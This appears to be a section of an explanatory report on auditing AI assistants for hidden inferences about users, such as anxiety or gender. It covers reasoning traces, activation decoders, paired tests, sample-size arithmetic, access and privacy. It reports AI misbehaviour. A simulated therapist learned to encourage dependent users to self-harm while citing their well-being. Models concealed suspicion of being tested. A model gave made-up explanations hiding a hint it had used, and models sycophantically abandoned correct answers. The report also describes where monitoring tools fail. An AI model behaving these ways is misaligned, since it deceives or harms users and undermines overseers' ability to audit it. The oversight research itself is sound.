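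A further experiment suggests when this method works. The researchers turned off Claude's reasoning and repeated the test of its confidence about its own behaviour. The effect of famous AI names kept at least 80% of its size, so most of it didn't depend on written reasoning. They also tried invented users whose profile stated that they tested AI systems for misbehaviour. Claude mentioned these users far more often, in up to 25% of responses, and turning off its reasoning reduced the effect to 45% of its original size. Written reasoning therefore seems more informative about facts the model is given than about what it infers, so it may be less useful for auditing silent inferences.

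An assistant's reasoning can mislead auditors even when it mentions the user. One simulated therapist that learned to encourage dependent users to harm themselves usually justified its advice by appealing to their well-being.

### Decoders that put internal activity into words

Each probe described earlier reads one property, which the auditor has to choose in advance. A decoder is more flexible. It is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, or answer questions about it, in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents decoders that accept any question. One of them uncovered a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state.

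Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to report what Llama models assume about their users. They checked the decoders' answers against the assumptions evident in the models' behaviour, which they call revealed beliefs. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and a model names an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan.

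On real conversations, the decoder for the smaller Llama model matched users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for simply asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. The second number matters more to an auditor, who wants to know what the model assumed, even if the assumption was wrong. But the decoder still got that belief wrong more than a quarter of the time, and the researchers had kept only conversations in which two follow-up requests revealed the same belief.

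Those follow-up requests were hard to find. Asking for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life or an obituary worked, but when asked for a story about the user, the model nearly always made the main character a woman. Requests that reveal inferences about neuroticism would probably be even harder to find, because few ordinary requests require a model to describe someone as anxious or not.

Reading a belief also doesn't show that it affects what the model does. An auditor who can edit the belief and see whether the model's answers change has much better evidence than one who can only read it. Choi and colleagues adjusted Llama's internal activity until the decoder's answer changed, for example from "female" to "male". Llama's own answers changed too when the decoder read every layer of the network, but much less reliably when it read only a middle layer. The forum post *Llama will abandon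 a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* describes a similar edit to an older Llama model. The model correctly worked out that the answer to a sum was 18, and the user insisted on 22. The model almost always gave in if the author had set its estimate of the user to "educated", and usually kept its answer if the estimate was "uneducated".

Auditors also benefit from knowing why a decoder gave a particular answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder with two parts. The first reduces the activity at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the second receives only those concepts and the auditor's question. When Llama refused to give instructions for things like building a bomb, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. A concept connected with legal matters was among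 the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This supports the decoder's answer, though it doesn't prove that legal considerations caused the refusals.

The concepts can also be hard to interpret. In one example where Llama had assumed that the user was a man, the concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Still, using the decoder often worked better than asking the model. When Llama had used a secret hint to answer a maths question and was asked how it got the answer, its explanation tended to be a made-up trick, while decoders were much more likely to reveal the hint. A user who asks an assistant whether it left something out because of their personality might also get a made-up explanation.

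### Decoders that need no question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a decoder at Anthropic that doesn't need a question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns the internal activity at one token into a few short paragraphs. The second sees only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the original numbers. Training the two together reduces the quantity

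$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where *h* is the list of numbers, *z* is the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the list recreated from it. If the description leaves out something important, the recreated numbers will be further from the originals and the error will be larger. The trained versions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

One of their cases is a silent inference about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had decided that the user was a Russian speaker. The message contained the word "vodka", but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated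 the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An auditor with a list of questions would probably not have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

Anthropic used the method to check models before release, mainly to see whether they suspected they were being tested. On 7 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, although the models never mentioned it.

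### How often decoders get it wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements, and the rate didn't fall as training went on. General themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean royal history, one description correctly identified the subject but named a historical source the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and check them by other means. The method is also too slow for long conversations, since it writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines.

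An auditor can check a statement about the text by reading the text, but has no such way to check "the model considers this user anxious". The score for how well the second copy recreates the numbers doesn't settle the matter either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether this score can tell a true description from a fluent one with a single false claim. The result was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the margin of error included 0.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains why. A description scores well if it leads back to the right numbers, whether or not it describes them truthfully.

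Other decoders also make many mistakes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several on texts of at most 64 tokens, with one question about the overall meaning and one about a detail. On a small Llama model, a decoder of the kind Anthropic described scored 38% on meaning and 47% on detail. The paper's new method did best, with about 60% on both.

A decoder that reads an assistant's internal activity may also give a correct answer by recovering the original text and drawing its own conclusions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) found that a Llama model given only the original text answered standard test questions as well as a decoder with access to the internal activity, at 64% each. If a decoder reports "anxious" after the user writes "I can't sleep", it may have inferred that from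 the text itself, rather than detecting an inference the assistant made. An auditor should give the same text to a model that has no access to the internal activity and check whether it reports the same thing.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the most relevant failure. A model had changed its answer to suit a user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. Decoders couldn't reliably distinguish this from a case where the preference had made no difference. Another weakness is that asking a decoder "Does the model think this user is anxious?" suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change scores by 10 percentage points.

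*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extends the method to use several layers and tokens at once, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims. It also reports that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks. For now, a decoder is most useful for suggesting what to look for, and a paired test can then check whether the suggested trait changes the answers.

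### A paired test for the two job offers

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether an assistant gives worse job advice to people it takes to be anxious. A good assistant should respond to a user who says "I can't sleep", so if the auditor added that sentence to half of the messages, a difference in the advice wouldn't show that the assistant had inferred a lasting trait.

A better test puts the cues in earlier conversations and keeps the job request identical. The user frets about a parking fine and a dental appointment in one version of the history, and asks about them calmly in the other. If the answers about the jobs differ, the assistant has carried something over from the earlier chats.

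The auditor has to check that these histories convey anxiety. One way is to collect messages from people who have taken a neuroticism questionnaire, then build the histories from phrases that distinguish high scorers from low scorers. Independent readers can then confirm that the two histories differ in how anxious the user seems, but not in apparent age, gender or education. Without this check, the test might detect a reaction to gender instead, since a single emoji can change which gender a model infers. The histories should also be equally long, because extra text can make some models more sycophantic regardless of its content.

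The requests should cover many pairs of jobs and vary whether the riskier one comes first. Each conversation needs the same version of the assistant and a fresh account or reset memory. A further group of conversations, with calm histories that differ only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby, would show how much the answers vary for no good reason.

The auditor should decide in advance what to record:

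| Outcome | What graders look for |
|---|---|
| Tone | How many sentences reassure the user |
| Presentation of risk | Whether the answer gives the chance of failure, the chance of survival or both |
| Omitted option | Whether the answer covers the pay and the risks of both jobs |
| Sales pressure | Whether the answer recommends a paid service that the user didn't ask about |

Testing four outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm. If each has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The auditor can reduce this risk by naming one main outcome beforehand, such as omissions, or by using a stricter threshold for all four.

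Graders shouldn't be able to tell which history an answer came from. Even when the history is removed, the answer can reveal it, for example by opening with "I know you've been worrying a lot lately." One group of graders could rate the tone, while another checks for omissions in copies with the reassuring sentences removed.

Graders can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues used a model to grade the borderline requests without telling it who the user was. To check the model's grades, a researcher graded 25 of the responses and agreed with it on 92% to 96% of them, depending on the question. That is encouraging, but with only 25 responses, the true rate behind the 92% figure could be as low as about 75%.

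### How many conversations the test needs

If the assistant leaves out one of the jobs in 20% of its answers to calm users and 25% of its answers to anxious ones, the auditor needs enough conversations to distinguish this difference from chance.

By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. The observed difference then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation. Auditors also usually want an 80% probability of detecting a real difference, which is called 80% power. For that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. With *n* conversations in each group and omission rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error is

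$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Setting the difference between the rates equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75\,]}{(0.25-0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

The test therefore needs about 1,090 conversations per group, or 2,180 in total. The number depends heavily on how large a difference the auditor wants to detect:

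| Outcome | Calm users | Anxious users | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted job | 20% | 30% | 290 |
| Omitted job | 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| Omitted job | 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| Coaching pitch | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Using the same job request in both groups can reduce the number of conversations needed, because some pairs of jobs lead to omissions for everybody. If only 15% of matched pairs had a job left out of one answer but not the other, about 470 pairs would be enough. Grading errors increase the number needed. If graders misjudged 8% of answers in each direction, the apparent difference would shrink from 5 points to 4.2, and the test would need about 1,750 conversations per group. Covering many job offers also matters, because asking about the same two jobs 1,090 times would show only how the assistant handles those two.

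Finding no significant difference doesn't prove there is none. If both groups came out at 20%, the 95% margin of error would still be about 3.4 points either way.

An average can also hide a serious problem that affects few people. Suppose the assistant always left out the risky job for the 2% of the anxious group who seemed most dependent, and treated the rest normally. The group's omission rate would rise only from 20% to 21.6%, and the auditor would need about 10,000 conversations per group to detect the difference. Writing histories for very dependent users and testing them separately would take far fewer conversations.

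### Which differences are justified

In most of the Claude study's tasks, the user's name was clearly irrelevant, so almost any difference in the responses was a fault. But anxiety can be relevant to career advice, so the auditor has to count the differences and judge whether they are justified.

Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would approve of the personalized behaviour. The auditor can ask actual people after showing them both answers and explaining why they differ. But their approval may not be enough, because people can like an answer that leaves them misinformed.

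The auditor could test the presentation of risk directly by recruiting people high and low in neuroticism, randomly giving each person either the gentler or the plain answer, and asking how likely the start-up is to fail. As with learning styles, the assistant has a good reason to distinguish between the groups only if anxious readers judge the risk more accurately with the gentler answer and calm readers with the plain one. If the gentler answer makes anxious readers underestimate the risk, it misleads the people it is meant to help.

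Omissions are easier to judge because the user asked about both jobs. The auditor could add a version in which the user writes, "I don't mind taking risks." If the assistant still leaves out the start-up more often for users with anxious histories, it is letting its guess override what the user told it. In another version, the user writes that they have ruled out the start-up, so the assistant should leave it out.

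If coaching pitches increase, the auditor could check whether the assistant recommends free help, such as a friend's opinion or a university careers service, equally often. If only the paid recommendations increase, concern for the user is a poor explanation for the change.

### Who can run which test

| Method | Outside researchers | The company | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | On released products | Also before release | On released products |
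| Stored records | Their own, or ones that users donate | All | Can demand them |
| Written reasoning | Often only a summary | In full | Can demand it |
| Internal activity | Only for models with public weights | In full | Need the company's cooperation or a legal order |

Paired tests are the most useful method for outside researchers, but they have to test the product that people actually use. The direct access to models that developers sell for use in other software is convenient for running thousands of conversations, but it usually lacks the consumer app's memory, hidden instructions and advertising. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran Claude Code automatically. It left out the user's email address, one of the cues they wanted to study, so they had to rebuild the text that a real user's session would have sent. They also published nearly 674,000 transcripts, so anyone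 can check their grading.

A company can use all four methods and can test a change before releasing it. It could also turn off personalization for a random sample of users and see which answers change, which outsiders can't do. But a company whose assistant sells more coaching to anxious people has little reason to publish that result.

Regulators can make up for part of this. Data protection authorities in the EU can order a company to hand over personal data and explain how it uses them, and the US Federal Trade Commission can demand internal documents. These powers work best when the regulator already has some idea of what to ask for, and a paired test by outsiders could provide that. For example, if user histories that suggest anxiety raise omissions by 5 points, a regulator can ask for the stored notes and instructions behind those answers.

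### The privacy cost of an audit

Audits need realistic conversations, and the most realistic are real users' chats. But donated chat histories may reveal the donors' health and relationships, as well as other people's secrets. If the auditor also gives donors a neuroticism questionnaire, the audit creates a record of their personality that is probably more reliable than the assistant's.

Removing the stored profile from the data isn't enough to protect users. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed that when an assistant deals with other people or businesses on a user's behalf, an outsider can work out some of what it has retained about the user by making only ordinary requests, without seeing any records. For example, an assistant that keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned food preferences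 may reveal that its user is vegetarian. By the researchers' measure, their method recovered more than six times as much as the best earlier attack, and it also worked on commercial memory services.

Paired tests also depend on a profile leaving traces in the assistant's behaviour. When an assistant adapts strongly to its user, it is easier to audit, but others can also more easily infer the user's profile from its responses. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that filtering individual responses still let through a good deal of information, while stricter controls reduced the leak but made the assistant less useful to its own user.

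Auditors can avoid most of the risk by using invented users, as Zhong and colleagues did for the general public. Invented histories may lack the indirect cues that real people give, so some tests will still need volunteers. For those tests, auditors can publish group results instead of transcripts, because the assistant's answers about jobs, holidays and insurance could reveal that a volunteer is anxious even after the auditor has removed the volunteer's name and messages.
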